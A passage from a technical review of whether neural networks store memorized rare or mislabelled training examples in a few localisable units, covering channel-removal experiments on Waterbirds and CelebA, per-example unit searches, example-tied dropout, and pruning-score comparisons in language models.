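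The pattern could come from two effects combined. Answering "waterbird" more often lowers accuracy on landbirds on water and raises it on waterbirds on land, while relying less on the background raises accuracy on both. If the second and third channels carry information about the background, removing them would offset some of the loss on landbirds on water and add to the gain on waterbirds on land. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell instead, the model may have shifted back towards answering "landbird". Signed changes in accuracy for each value of *k* would distinguish these explanations.

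Channels can also interact. Meyes and colleagues found that removing some pairs of units from their digit classifier had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. An uneven change in effect as the number of removed channels goes from one to three is therefore not enough on its own to count against localisation.

Removing units does consistently damage a chosen class in other networks. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit in one layer of AlexNet most reduced accuracy on a given kind of scene. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that scene by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made almost no difference. They chose the units by measuring the damage directly, which is a much stronger selection method than ranking by weights or gradients. But they also found that units with larger weights tended to matter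 more, both for overall accuracy and for the class whose accuracy fell most, so the weight norm can be informative about particular classes.

### How well do the results fit memorization?

If removing two channels chosen by gradient norm lowered training accuracy on landbirds on water by 11.96 percentage points, accuracy fell from 47.83% to 35.87%, almost the same as the network's test accuracy on this group, 35.68%. This fits the memorization account well, because training accuracy would fall to about the test level if the removal erased whatever the network knew only about the training pictures.

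This might be a coincidence, since 11.96 points is the largest of several minority changes and the others do not all match the gap. For waterbirds on land, training accuracy probably rose by six pictures, which took it further from the test accuracy of 56.98%. A better test would be to check which 22 landbirds on water the network began to misclassify. If similar networks trained without those pictures misclassify most of them, there would be good reason to think the two channels are part of the memory. The match with test accuracy would mean little if the 22 were just the pictures with the smallest margins.

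The smaller changes in test accuracy are also some evidence for memorization, because the shift model doesn't predict them. For waterbirds on land, it predicts a slightly larger change on the test set, where accuracy is closer to 50%. However, standard training may have pushed many rare training pictures just over the decision boundary, where any disturbance can push them back. Classifying those pictures correctly would depend on adjustments specific to the training set, but these could be spread over the whole network. The training figures are also imprecise, because a few waterbirds on land can change them by several points.

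The low starting accuracy is a bigger problem, because removing units can only erase memory of the 88 landbirds on water that the network classified correctly. Judging by the test accuracy, the network would have classified about 66 of the group's 184 pictures correctly without having seen them. So memorization could account for only about 22 correct classifications, or 12% of the group.

The removals would be better tested on a network that had finished memorising, like the one Sagawa et al. trained for 300 epochs. When they stopped after one epoch, training accuracy on the worst group was only 7.1%. You et al. trained for up to 100 epochs and chose the final version by validation accuracy, which favours networks that generalise over those that have memorised the most. A fully trained network would classify all 240 minority pictures correctly before any units were removed, so any change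 in accuracy on them would be a fall, and the absolute values would no longer be ambiguous.

The test can be more precise on CelebA, where a 5-point change in accuracy on blond men corresponds to about 69 training pictures, compared with three for waterbirds on land. The common groups also make a shift between classes easier to recognise. With the CelebA accuracies given earlier, a shift of 0.2 towards "not blond" would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points on blond men and 2.6 points on blond women, and raise it by 0.4 points on non-blond women. Erasing what the network had memorized about blond men should instead leave the women's results almost unchanged.

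## Searching for the units behind a single example

If a network stores each rare picture in different units, no short list of channels could contain them all, so removing the same few channels for every picture in a group is a poor test. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) instead search for a separate set of units for each training example. They remove one unit at a time until the network's prediction for that example changes.

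In their main experiments, they gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures a wrong label at random and trained ResNet-9, a small relative of ResNet-50. The network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, as with the shuffled labels of Morcos and colleagues. In the bird experiments, by contrast, it was unclear which pictures the network had memorized.

### How the search works

For a training picture *x* with training label *y*, the search goes as follows:

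1. Add random (Gaussian) noise to the picture five times and average the network's outputs for the five noisy copies.
2. Compute the loss of this averaged output for the label *y*, and subtract the average loss on a random batch of training pictures.
3. Compute the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights, and choose the unit with the largest value.
4. Set that unit's output to zero.
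5. Repeat from step 1 with the altered network until the prediction for *x* changes.

The score of unit *j* in layer *l* is therefore

score(*l*, *j*) = [∇(loss on *x* − average loss on other pictures)]ⱼ

where the gradient is with respect to the weights of layer *l*. The second loss is there to protect other examples, so that the search prefers a unit that matters mainly to this picture over one that every picture needs. It may have little effect on the first choice. Near the end of training, the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, so subtracting it hardly changes the scores, apart from the randomness of the batch. It matters more after the first removals, which move the network away from the minimum.

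The noise helps the search avoid adversarial weaknesses. Tiny, carefully chosen changes can flip many predictions, and a gradient-based search might find one of these instead of the units that normally produce the answer. Averaging over noisy copies favours units that matter for both the picture and very similar ones.

The search removes whole channels in convolutional layers but individual weights in linear layers. The paper calls both "neurons", so the counts below mix units of very different sizes.

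The printed score is only loosely related to the effect of removing a unit. On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe the chosen unit as the one whose removal would raise the loss on the example most. The first-order estimate of that effect is −*w*·*g* for a weight *w* with gradient *g*, but the score contains only the gradient. If the gradient is 0.3, removing a weight of −2 should raise the loss by about 0.6 and removing a weight of +2 should lower it by about 0.6, yet both weights get the same score. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the thousands of gradients in a channel into one number. These flaws matter less than they would in a fixed ranking because the search continues until the prediction changes, so a bad choice makes the set of units larger than necessary but cannot produce a false flip.

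Recomputing the scores after each removal also accounts for the units already removed, which a fixed list doesn't. But it is slower, since five removals for each of the 56 waterbirds on land would take about 280 gradient computations, compared with one for the group's gradient ranking.

### Fewer removals for mislabelled pictures

Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. Flipping the model's prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the memorized pictures needed fewer than ten.

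The number of removals is also a fairly good detector of wrong labels. A random mislabelled picture needs fewer removals than a random correctly labelled one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on when the network learns or forgets a picture, score 87% and 93% on the same measure.

Each picture's count is an average over 30 training runs. Averaging makes the counts more reliable, but it can't show that the same units are responsible each time, since channel 40 in one network has no counterpart in another.

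Accuracy on the rest of the training set was 10% higher after removing the units found for mislabelled pictures than after removing those found for correctly labelled pictures. This is weaker evidence of specialised units than it seems, because the search removed about three times as many units for the correctly labelled pictures. Comparing accuracy after equal numbers of removals would be fairer. The search could also have removed fewer units for mislabelled pictures only because the network classifies them by smaller margins.

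The selected units were scattered over several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of picture. Maini and colleagues got a compatible result from an experiment on whole layers. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

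They repeated the layer experiment with correctly labelled but atypical pictures, which are more like waterbirds on land. This time they found no layer that the network needed for memorization and concluded that such memories are more dispersed. But a layer retrained on typical pictures may classify atypical ones correctly by ordinary generalisation, which can't happen with random wrong labels. The unit search used only mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled ones from the same dataset, so it doesn't show how many units an atypical picture needs.

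Their measurements during training are also relevant to the gradient norm. The mislabelled 10% of pictures contributed a total gradient about as long as that of the other 90%. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the cosine between the two groups' gradients was below −0.75 in every layer. This is close to the cancellation derived earlier for two groups, where the total gradients have equal length and a cosine of −1. Maini and colleagues measured whole layers, so we don't know whether the gradients also cancel within each unit, which they must do for the two groups' unit rankings to match.

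### The same search on blond men

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) applied the search to a ResNet-50 with standard training on CelebA, using 100 images of blond men and 100 images from the other groups. The search generally needed to remove considerably fewer units for the images of blond men. Removing the units found for one of these images also lowered worst-group accuracy on the training set less than removing the units found for an image from another group. Nanfack and Belilovsky interpret both results as signs that the network memorizes minority examples.

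The second result is some evidence against the network relying on one small set of units for all blond men. If it did, removing those units to flip the prediction for one blond man should also flip many others, and the group's training accuracy should fall sharply. It didn't, and the protection of other examples can't explain why, because only about one picture in a random batch of 100 shows a blond man. The number of units removed again complicates the comparison, since removing fewer units tends to do less damage.

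They then removed each blond man's units and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set, which improved in about 75% of cases. A uniform shift towards "not blond" is an unlikely explanation, because it would cause more errors on new blond men as well as on the one in the training set. The improvement fits the idea that what the network memorized about individual men interferes with recognising others. However, they do not report the effect of removing the same number of random units, which might also improve accuracy on a group the network mostly gets wrong.

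### Small sets need not be shared

You et al. claim that a few channels serve a whole minority group, but finding a few units for each example doesn't establish this. A search might find five channels for each of the 56 waterbirds on land. If the five are the same every time, removing them would disturb predictions for the whole group. If no two sets overlap, the group depends on 280 channels, and removing one set might flip the prediction for only one bird. The average number of removals per example is five in both cases. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, non-overlapping sets of five would take up about a quarter of ResNet-50's channels.

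Some units in the CIFAR-10 experiment must also be shared between pictures. About 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures had wrong labels. If the results for the 1,000 tested pictures hold for the rest, at 5.1 units each, their sets would contain about 25,500 units in total, counting repeats. A typical ResNet-9 has only about 2,200 channels and 5,000 weights in its final layer, so each unit would belong to more than three sets on average. The combination of units would then be particular to a picture.

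A single prediction can also depend on several different sets of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this in three small language models with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their outputs with their outputs for the first step alone, which asks for the main character (Simba). This made the model prefer the first-step answer for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer, mostly when the model's original preference was weak.

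*Finding DoRI* (2025) reports a related result for image-generating diffusion models, where different pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorized image. A flipped prediction also does not prove that the information is gone. *Through the Looking Glass* found that in language models, removing more of the top-ranked units can restore a prediction that removing fewer had changed.

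Applying the set of units found for one rare example to the others tests whether the examples share units. Yavuz did this with the selected neurons. On the question they were selected for, the replacement typically lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, enough to reverse it. On other questions, it lowered the preference by only 0.09 to 0.18 times its original size. The same test on the 100 blond men would show how many of the other 99 each man's units affect.

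A unit that appears in many sets may still carry no information specific to the group. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found that the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. Their outputs were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed them but did not use them to distinguish between cities. A channel that appears in many blond men's sets would need the same test, replacing its values with those from photographs of other people.

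### Training a network to keep memories apart

Maini and colleagues also found a way to create localisation instead of searching for it. Ordinary dropout switches off random units at each training step. Their method, example-tied dropout, decides in advance which units are active for which example:

- A fixed fraction of the units in each layer, the generalisation units, is always active.
- Each training example also has its own fixed selection from the remaining units, the memorization units. These are active when the network trains on that example.
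- After training, all the memorization units are switched off.

They trained ResNet-9 this way on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), each with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the network gives the training label, or the correct label for test pictures.

| Dataset | Mislabelled, before → after | Correctly labelled, before → after | Test, before → after |
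|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The network seems to retain almost nothing of the memorized labels. Even a network that had never seen the mislabelled pictures would sometimes give them their wrong labels. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the test accuracies after removal imply that this would happen for 1.9% of the mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10, 0.1% in MNIST and 1.2% in SVHN. The measured rates are only slightly higher.

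The smaller number of active units isn't enough to explain this, because networks with ordinary dropout or with most of their connections missing still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10. The method also loses some correctly labelled pictures. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, and a rare but legitimate picture could easily be among them.

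*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapts the method to language models and explains why memories collect in the assigned units. Training on many examples reinforces what they have in common, but it partly overwrites what the shared units store about any one of them. The units assigned to an example are active less often, so they retain more about it.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried a stricter separation, in which repeated texts could change only the memorization neurons and all other texts could change only the remaining neurons. The model was worse at predicting new text, and removing the memorization neurons made it even worse, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

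In models with standard training, memorized random strings were easier to remove cleanly than memorized ordinary stories. Wrong labels resemble random strings, so results on mislabelled pictures may overstate how easily one can separate a natural rare picture from the rest of what a network has learned. Example-tied dropout shows that training can keep memories apart, but it is not evidence that standard training does.

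### Worst-group accuracy with FairDropout

FairDropout is Nanfack and Belilovsky's version of example-tied dropout for larger, pretrained networks and spurious correlations. In an initial test on CelebA, they placed it after the third block of ResNet-50 and kept 20% of the units there always active. Worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the memorization units on and about 80% with them off. New photographs have no assigned units, so the 45% figure depends on which memorization units were on for them.

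They then compared FairDropout with other methods on five datasets, without using group labels for training or tuning. The datasets were the two familiar ones, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors), MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, where negation often goes with contradiction) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays). One of the other methods, DFR, retrains only the network's final layer on validation data. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

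| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout | DFR | FairDropout, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 77.6 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | 57.6 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 70.3 |

FairDropout beat standard training on every dataset, by 2 to 20 points. The gain on CelebA was 6.5 points, far less than in the initial test, because standard training did much better in this benchmark.

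On Waterbirds, DFR did better than FairDropout even though DFR left all the convolutional channels unchanged. The channels must already have contained enough information to classify most of the rare birds, so the errors after standard training came largely from how the final layer used that information. Nanfack and Belilovsky suggest that features learned on ImageNet transfer unusually well to this artificial dataset.

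The results also depend on tuning. In separate CelebA runs, increasing the share of always-active units from 20% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%. A larger share of always-active units may memorize more, but it also gives the final network more active units, which could affect accuracy in other ways. Nanfack and Belilovsky leave open whether the always-active units memorize less. Training a network with only those units would show how much of the gain comes from the smaller layer.

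## Are a few units special, or are rare examples easy to disturb?

The removal experiments have two competing explanations. The first is localisation, where the network depends on a few top-ranked channels for its answers on the rare pictures, so removing them lowers accuracy on the rare groups but hardly changes it on the common ones. The second is fragility, where many rare pictures lie close to the decision boundary, so removing almost any set of channels that disturbs the network by a similar amount changes the answers on those pictures first.

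Either explanation would account for the larger changes that You et al. observed in the rare groups. But the two predict different results from removing other channels of similar strength.

### What removing random channels would show

Suppose that removing a channel shifts the margins of a group's pictures by δ. Only pictures with a margin within δ of zero, the decision boundary, can change sides. For a small shift,

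change in accuracy ≈ ρ × |δ|

where ρ is the density of the group's margins at zero, meaning the share of its pictures per unit of margin at the boundary.

Under pure fragility, δ depends only on the channel and ρ only on the group, so removing any channel changes the rare group ρ(rare) / ρ(common) times as much as the common group. Under localisation, a special channel also has a larger δ for the rare group, so the ratio of the rare group's change to the common group's is larger for that channel than for others.

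To test this, one can remove random channels from the same layers, with similar weight norms, and compare the factors. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Channels removed | Change in rare group | Change in common group | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 10 points | 1 point | 10 |
| Matched random, under fragility | 4 points | 0.4 points | 10 |
| Matched random, under localisation | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 |

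Top-ranked channels can do more damage than random ones without being specific to the rare examples. In the fragility example, they do 2.5 times as much damage as random channels to both groups, which only shows that they have a stronger effect overall.

### Why small margins make a group sensitive

Tran and colleagues provide some of the mathematics behind fragility. They define a group's excess loss as the rise in its average loss after pruning, and prove that

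excess loss ≤ ‖*g*‖*d* + ½λ*d*² + terms of order *d*³.

Here *g* is the gradient of the group's loss, λ is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (the steepest curvature), and *d* is the length of the change in the weights. The bound does not depend on which weights change. Removing any channel with a weight norm of 1.4 gives *d* = 1.4, which is a reason to match the norm in a control. But the bound is only an upper limit, so two removals with the same *d* can still have very different effects, and localisation isn't ruled out.

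Tran and colleagues also bound λ for two classes, and one part of the bound contains *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to one of the classes. This product is 0.25 when the two classes are equally probable and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 98%, so a picture in the first case can contribute about 13 times as much curvature as one in the second, other things being equal.

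Their experiments on face photographs fit this. They removed the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 that classified ethnicity. Accuracy on the largest group, 42% of the data, hardly changed and even rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy on the smallest group, 7% of the data, dropped sharply. A small group can therefore lose the most accuracy even when the top-ranked weights remain. However, pruning a large share of a network is a much bigger intervention than removing three channels.

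Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found a similar imbalance on CelebA in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained a network to recognise blond hair and checked which portraits compression affected. Attributes rare in the training set were over-represented among those portraits.

### Disturbing the network without choosing units

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Nilesh Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, then blurred every training picture, leaving the network unchanged, and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two rare groups, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. So rare pictures can be about ten times as sensitive as common ones even when nobody has selected any units. The label changed for 293 common pictures and 169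 rare ones.

Kumar's explanation, which resembles that of Bayat and colleagues, is that the network classifies common pictures by a shared rule and fits the exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions are easier to disturb. On this view, the network memorizes rare pictures but does not necessarily store them in a few channels.

However, Kumar chose the blur to destroy fine detail while preserving coarse structure and colour, so it should obscure a beak more than a forest. If the network had classified every training picture correctly before blurring, its predictions on the blurred pictures matched the background for about 70% of rare pictures and 93% to 97% of common ones. A network that relies on the background when the blur hides the bird would produce this result even if the rare pictures had large margins.

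Blurring only the background would help distinguish these possibilities. Many rare pictures should still change label if they are sensitive to any disturbance, but most should keep their label if the changes come from the bird losing its detail.

Kumar also used only one dataset and one training run, and did not vary the size of the blur. His preliminary results suggest that the contrast is weaker earlier in training. This matters for the comparison with the network in the removal experiments, which still misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water.

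In their slides, You and colleagues describe another experiment that doesn't select units. They replaced one layer at a time with its own weights from 5 to 40 epochs earlier, and called a layer sensitive for a group if this changed the group's accuracy by 1%. More layers tended to be sensitive for the minority groups. We would expect this if rare examples are easy to disturb, but the threshold is also easier to reach in small groups. If they measured training accuracy, a change on one picture was enough to make a layer sensitive for waterbirds on land, compared with 35 pictures for landbirds on land.

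### On CelebA, the changes follow accuracy

When You and colleagues repeated the removal on CelebA, the results for women changed too, which would be unexpected if the removal had only erased memories of blond men. The table compares their figures for removing one channel with the accuracies from their slides. The last column uses the same log-odds model as for Waterbirds, with a shift of 0.42 towards "blond" chosen to match the result for blond men.

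| Group | Accuracy in the slides | Reported change | Net change in pictures | Change predicted by the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 99.86% | 0.26 points | About 170 | Fall of 0.07 |
| Non-blond women | 97.78% | 2.64 points | About 1,890 | Fall of 1.13 |
| Blond women | 85.88% | 4.85 points | About 1,110 | Rise of 4.39 |
| Blond men | 36.99% | 10.24 points | 142 | Rise of 10.24 |

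Accuracy changed more in groups where it was lower. Group size doesn't explain the order as well. The training set has slightly fewer non-blond men than non-blond women, but the men's accuracy changed only a tenth as much. Blond women's accuracy changed almost half as much as blond men's, even though blond women make up 14% of the training set.

The accuracies also suggest the direction of the changes. Accuracy could rise by at most 2.22 points on non-blond women and 0.14 on non-blond men. Both groups changed by more than that, so both changes must be falls if these accuracies apply. That fits a shift towards "blond", which would have *raised* accuracy on blond men. The shift model also underestimates the changes in the two non-blond groups, by factors of about two and four. If the removed channel mainly served blond men, we would expect the model to overestimate those changes.

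This is only suggestive. You et al. don't say whether the accuracies in their slides are for training or test pictures, or whether they come from the network used in the removal experiments. The Waterbirds accuracies clearly come from a different network. It is also unclear which ranking they used for CelebA, so we can't tell whether they removed the same channel for every group.

### Both rare groups can fall together

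On Waterbirds, small margins and a uniform shift towards one answer can't explain all of the lost accuracy. When You et al. replaced the weights of one, two or three top channels with small random numbers, average accuracy fell in both minority groups under both rankings. It fell by 2.84 to 11.80 points for landbirds on water and by 2.19 to 6.97 points for waterbirds on land. A uniform shift would have raised accuracy in one of these groups, because they have opposite labels.

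Random changes in the margins don't explain the falls either. If the removal pushed margins up as often as down, about as many landbirds on water should have become correct as incorrect, since the network initially got 47.83% of them right. Something must have pushed the rare pictures towards the answer their background suggests.

Localisation would explain this if the altered channels stored the correct answers for those pictures. But losing information about the bird anywhere in the network could have the same effect, because the background would then have more influence. If that is the cause, removing suitable random channels should also lower accuracy in both rare groups.

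These results also cast doubt on the earlier inference from rounding that zeroing channels *raised* accuracy on waterbirds on land. You et al. report that random replacement and zeroing have very similar effects, so the two should usually change accuracy in the same direction.

### When weak classes fall behind, and when they catch up

If low accuracy makes a group fragile, pruning should do the most damage to classes with low accuracy, even when no class is rare. Good and colleagues tested this on datasets with the same number of pictures in each class. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, pruned individual weights by several methods, and then kept training the remaining weights.

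For each class, they measured the gap between its accuracy and the network's overall accuracy, divided by the overall accuracy. They then fitted a slope α across the classes:

gap after pruning = α × gap before pruning.

If α is above 1, pruning widens the gaps between weak and strong classes. If α is between 0 and 1, the gaps shrink. If α is negative, classes that were below average tend to end up above it. The table shows α for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with overall accuracy after pruning in brackets. Accuracy before pruning was about 89%.

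| Share of weights removed | Smallest weights | Smallest weight-times-gradient scores | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 (89.7%) | 0.93 (90.0%) | −1.40 (64.5%) |
| 75% | 0.95 (89.3%) | 0.98 (89.5%) | −0.76 (63.1%) |
| 90% | 1.06 (88.1%) | 1.13 (87.9%) | −0.97 (58.6%) |
| 95% | 1.24 (85.8%) | 1.37 (85.2%) | −1.19 (53.2%) |
| 98% | 1.79 (78.7%) | 1.91 (78.5%) | −0.99 (43.0%) |

According to the fitted slopes, a class with 80% accuracy before pruning would rise to about 81% if the smallest half of the weights were removed. If the smallest 98% were removed, it would fall to about 64%, a loss of 16 points when overall accuracy falls by less than 11.

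The results for heavy pruning therefore fit the fragility explanation. Light pruning slightly helps weak classes, probably partly because of the further training. Good and colleagues also tested CHIP, a newer method that removes whole channels. After light pruning, α was only 0.52, but overall accuracy had also risen from 88.6% to 93.4%. After much heavier pruning, α was 1.49. Under heavy pruning, α also tended to be larger in smaller networks.

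The results for random pruning don't fit the idea that weak classes are just easier to disturb. If they were, random damage should have hurt them most, but the gaps before pruning explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in the gaps afterwards. Removing a random half of the weights also raised the standard deviation of the class accuracies from about 6 points to about 39.

Good and colleagues conclude that a loss of overall accuracy is not enough to make weak classes fall further behind. It also matters which weights are removed, which is compatible with localisation. But their random pruning did so much damage that the network may have favoured some classes arbitrarily. The classes also started with fairly similar accuracies, whereas the Waterbirds groups ranged from 48% to 98%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what removing three random channels would do to a rare group.

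Their ranked pruning says little about the highest-ranked units either, and it doesn't include the gradient norm.

### The control with "non-critical" neurons

The most direct evidence for localisation would be a control in which removing other channels had little effect. You et al. describe such a control in their slides. They removed between 0.01% and 3% of the network's neurons, all ones they call non-critical, and report minimal changes in every group. In ResNet-50, 3% is about 800 channels. If removing 800 comparable channels really had no effect, fragility could hardly explain why removing two or three others changes accuracy on a rare group by 12 points.

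The figures themselves can't be right, at least as changes in accuracy. The slide lists nine amounts of pruning, and the results are identical in all nine rows:

| Group | Reported change in every row | One training picture |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.001338% | 0.029% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.003913% | 0.54% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.002857% | 1.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.004816% | 0.095% |

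Every reported change is smaller than the change a single picture would cause. Averaging over ten runs doesn't explain this, because the smallest possible nonzero average change for waterbirds on land would then be 0.18%, more than 60 times the reported figure. The numbers may measure something other than accuracy. The identical rows could also mean that the program tested the same network every time, perhaps because it never applied the mask, but only the code could confirm this.

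Even if the numbers were correct, the choice of channels would be a problem. You and colleagues don't say how they selected the non-critical neurons or whether these resembled the critical ones in layer or weight norm. If the non-critical neurons came from the bottom of the ranking, the control would only show that the ranking separates strong channels from weak ones, which could also be true if rare examples are easy to disturb. Their preprint has no random or matched control.

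A random control can support localisation, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on AlexNet, but they selected units by measured damage rather than by weight norm or gradient norm.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test could use the same dataset and architecture:

1. Train at least ten networks from different random seeds.
2. In each network, find the top three channels for each rare group by weight norm and by gradient norm.
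3. For each top-three set, draw up to 1,000 random sets from the same layers with similar weight norms.
4. Remove one set at a time by replacing each channel's output with its average, and test all four groups on the same altered network.
5. Record every picture's margin before and after, along with the signed change in accuracy.

Matching the random sets to the top-ranked set by weight norm isn't quite enough, because batch normalisation makes a filter's norm arbitrary. The random sets should also change the network's scores on common pictures by about as much as the top-ranked set does. The test is then whether the top-ranked set changes the scores on rare pictures more than the random sets do. Replacing each filter's output with its average avoids the arbitrary constants that zeroed filters can leave behind.

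Margins give much more information than accuracy in a group of 56 pictures. Removing units might halve the margins of 20 waterbirds on land without changing any of their predicted labels, and accuracy would not show this.

The comparison also needs common pictures that start out as difficult as the rare ones. In the network that You and colleagues altered, the 93 misclassified landbirds on land could be combined with 85 correctly classified ones to give an accuracy of 47.8%, almost the same as for landbirds on water. Combining 39 correctly classified waterbirds on water with 17 misclassified ones would exactly match the accuracy for waterbirds on land. The chosen pictures should also have margins similar to those of the rare ones.

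If small margins alone explain the results, the matched common pictures should change about as much as the rare ones. If the model relies more on the background when it loses information about the bird, accuracy should tend to rise on the common pictures and fall on the rare ones, because the background suggests the correct answer only for the common pictures. Localisation could produce the same pattern, so the random sets of channels are still necessary. If they produce it just as strongly, there is no reason to call the top-ranked channels special.

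A further precaution is to compute the gradient ranking on half of a rare group and measure the effect on the other half, so that the same pictures aren't used for both. If the channels matter for the whole group, the effect should carry over to the second half, but if the network stores each picture separately, most of the effect should stay in the first. CelebA is better for this test because half of its blond men is about 690 pictures, while half of the waterbirds on land is only 28.

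To support localisation, the top-ranked channels in most of the ten networks would have to affect the rare group more selectively than nearly all the matched random sets.

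## The same comparison in language models

Some experiments on language models include a control that the Waterbirds experiments lack: removing random units from the same layers as the selected ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses this control after ranking the units of five models in seven ways. One ranking uses weight size, but none uses the gradient norm. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tests a close relative of the gradient norm but not weight size alone. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, so together they allow an indirect comparison.

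### Rows and neurons

Eswar and colleagues rank individual rows of weight matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with seven matrices each (four for attention, plus the gate, up-projection and down-projection of the feed-forward layer). Together they have 1,376,256 rows. The model has no batch normalisation and no biases in these matrices, so a row with zero weights outputs exactly zero, whereas a zeroed filter in ResNet-50 can still output an arbitrary constant.

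Shilov and colleagues rank whole feed-forward neurons. In the notation used earlier for gated layers, with gate row *g*ⱼ and up-projection row *u*ⱼ, neuron *j* outputs

*h*ⱼ = φ(*g*ⱼ·*x*) (*u*ⱼ·*x*).

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons in each block, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron appears twice in the ranking of rows, once for its gate row and once for its up-projection row. Because φ(0) = 0, zeroing either row makes *h*ⱼ zero and so removes the whole neuron.

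### What each score uses

In this table, *w* is a row's weight vector, *x* is the matrix's input vector, and *y* = *w*·*x* is the row's output for one token (a word or part of a word). *L* is the loss or another number computed from the model's output.

| Score | Formula | Uses text | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight | Average of abs(*w*ₖ) | No | No |
| Wanda, summed over the row | Σₖ abs(*w*ₖ) × typical size of *x*ₖ | Yes | No |
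| Mean activation | Average of abs(*y*) | Yes | No |
| Gradient alone | abs(∂*L*/∂*y*) | Yes | Yes |
| Activation times gradient | abs(*y* × ∂*L*/∂*y*) | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | *w* · ∫₀¹ ∇*L*(α*w*) dα | Yes | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the output passed back to the row | Yes | Yes |

The mean absolute weight is roughly proportional to the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights, so it gives long rows little advantage. Wanda, a method for pruning single weights, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. Eswar and colleagues adapted it by summing these products over the row.

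Two of the gradient scores are closely related to scores from earlier sections. For one token, the chain rule gives

∇*L*(*w*) = (∂*L*/∂*y*) *x*.

The length of this vector is abs(∂*L*/∂*y*) × ‖*x*‖. All rows of a matrix receive the same *x*, so ranking them by gradient norm gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient alone. With many tokens the match is only approximate, because gradients from different tokens can cancel. Taking the dot product with *w* gives

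*w*·∇*L*(*w*) = *y* × ∂*L*/∂*y*,

so activation times gradient is the size of the weight-times-gradient score. Shilov and colleagues use the neuron's output *h*ⱼ instead of *y*. If *h*ⱼ is the product defined above, the second identity still holds exactly for the up-projection row. The first holds only roughly, because the gate's value also multiplies the gradient.

Integrated gradients average the slope along a path from zero to the actual value. If only one row's weights move along the path, the integral equals *L*(*w*) − *L*(0), the exact effect of removing the row. On the curve 1 − e^(−5*x*), where a single slope recovered 3% of the effect, integrated gradients would recover all of it. But computing a separate path for every row would take far too long, so practical versions move many values together, and each score is a share of their joint effect.

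Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output. At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance score among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed, so the total stays roughly constant. Eswar and colleagues used a version with special rules for attention.

### Removing the bottom and the top of each ranking

Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia and ranked all the rows of a model together. They then zeroed a growing share of the rows without retraining, starting from the bottom of the ranking in one series of tests and from the top in another. If the ranking is good, zeroing the bottom rows should do little damage and zeroing the top rows should do a lot.

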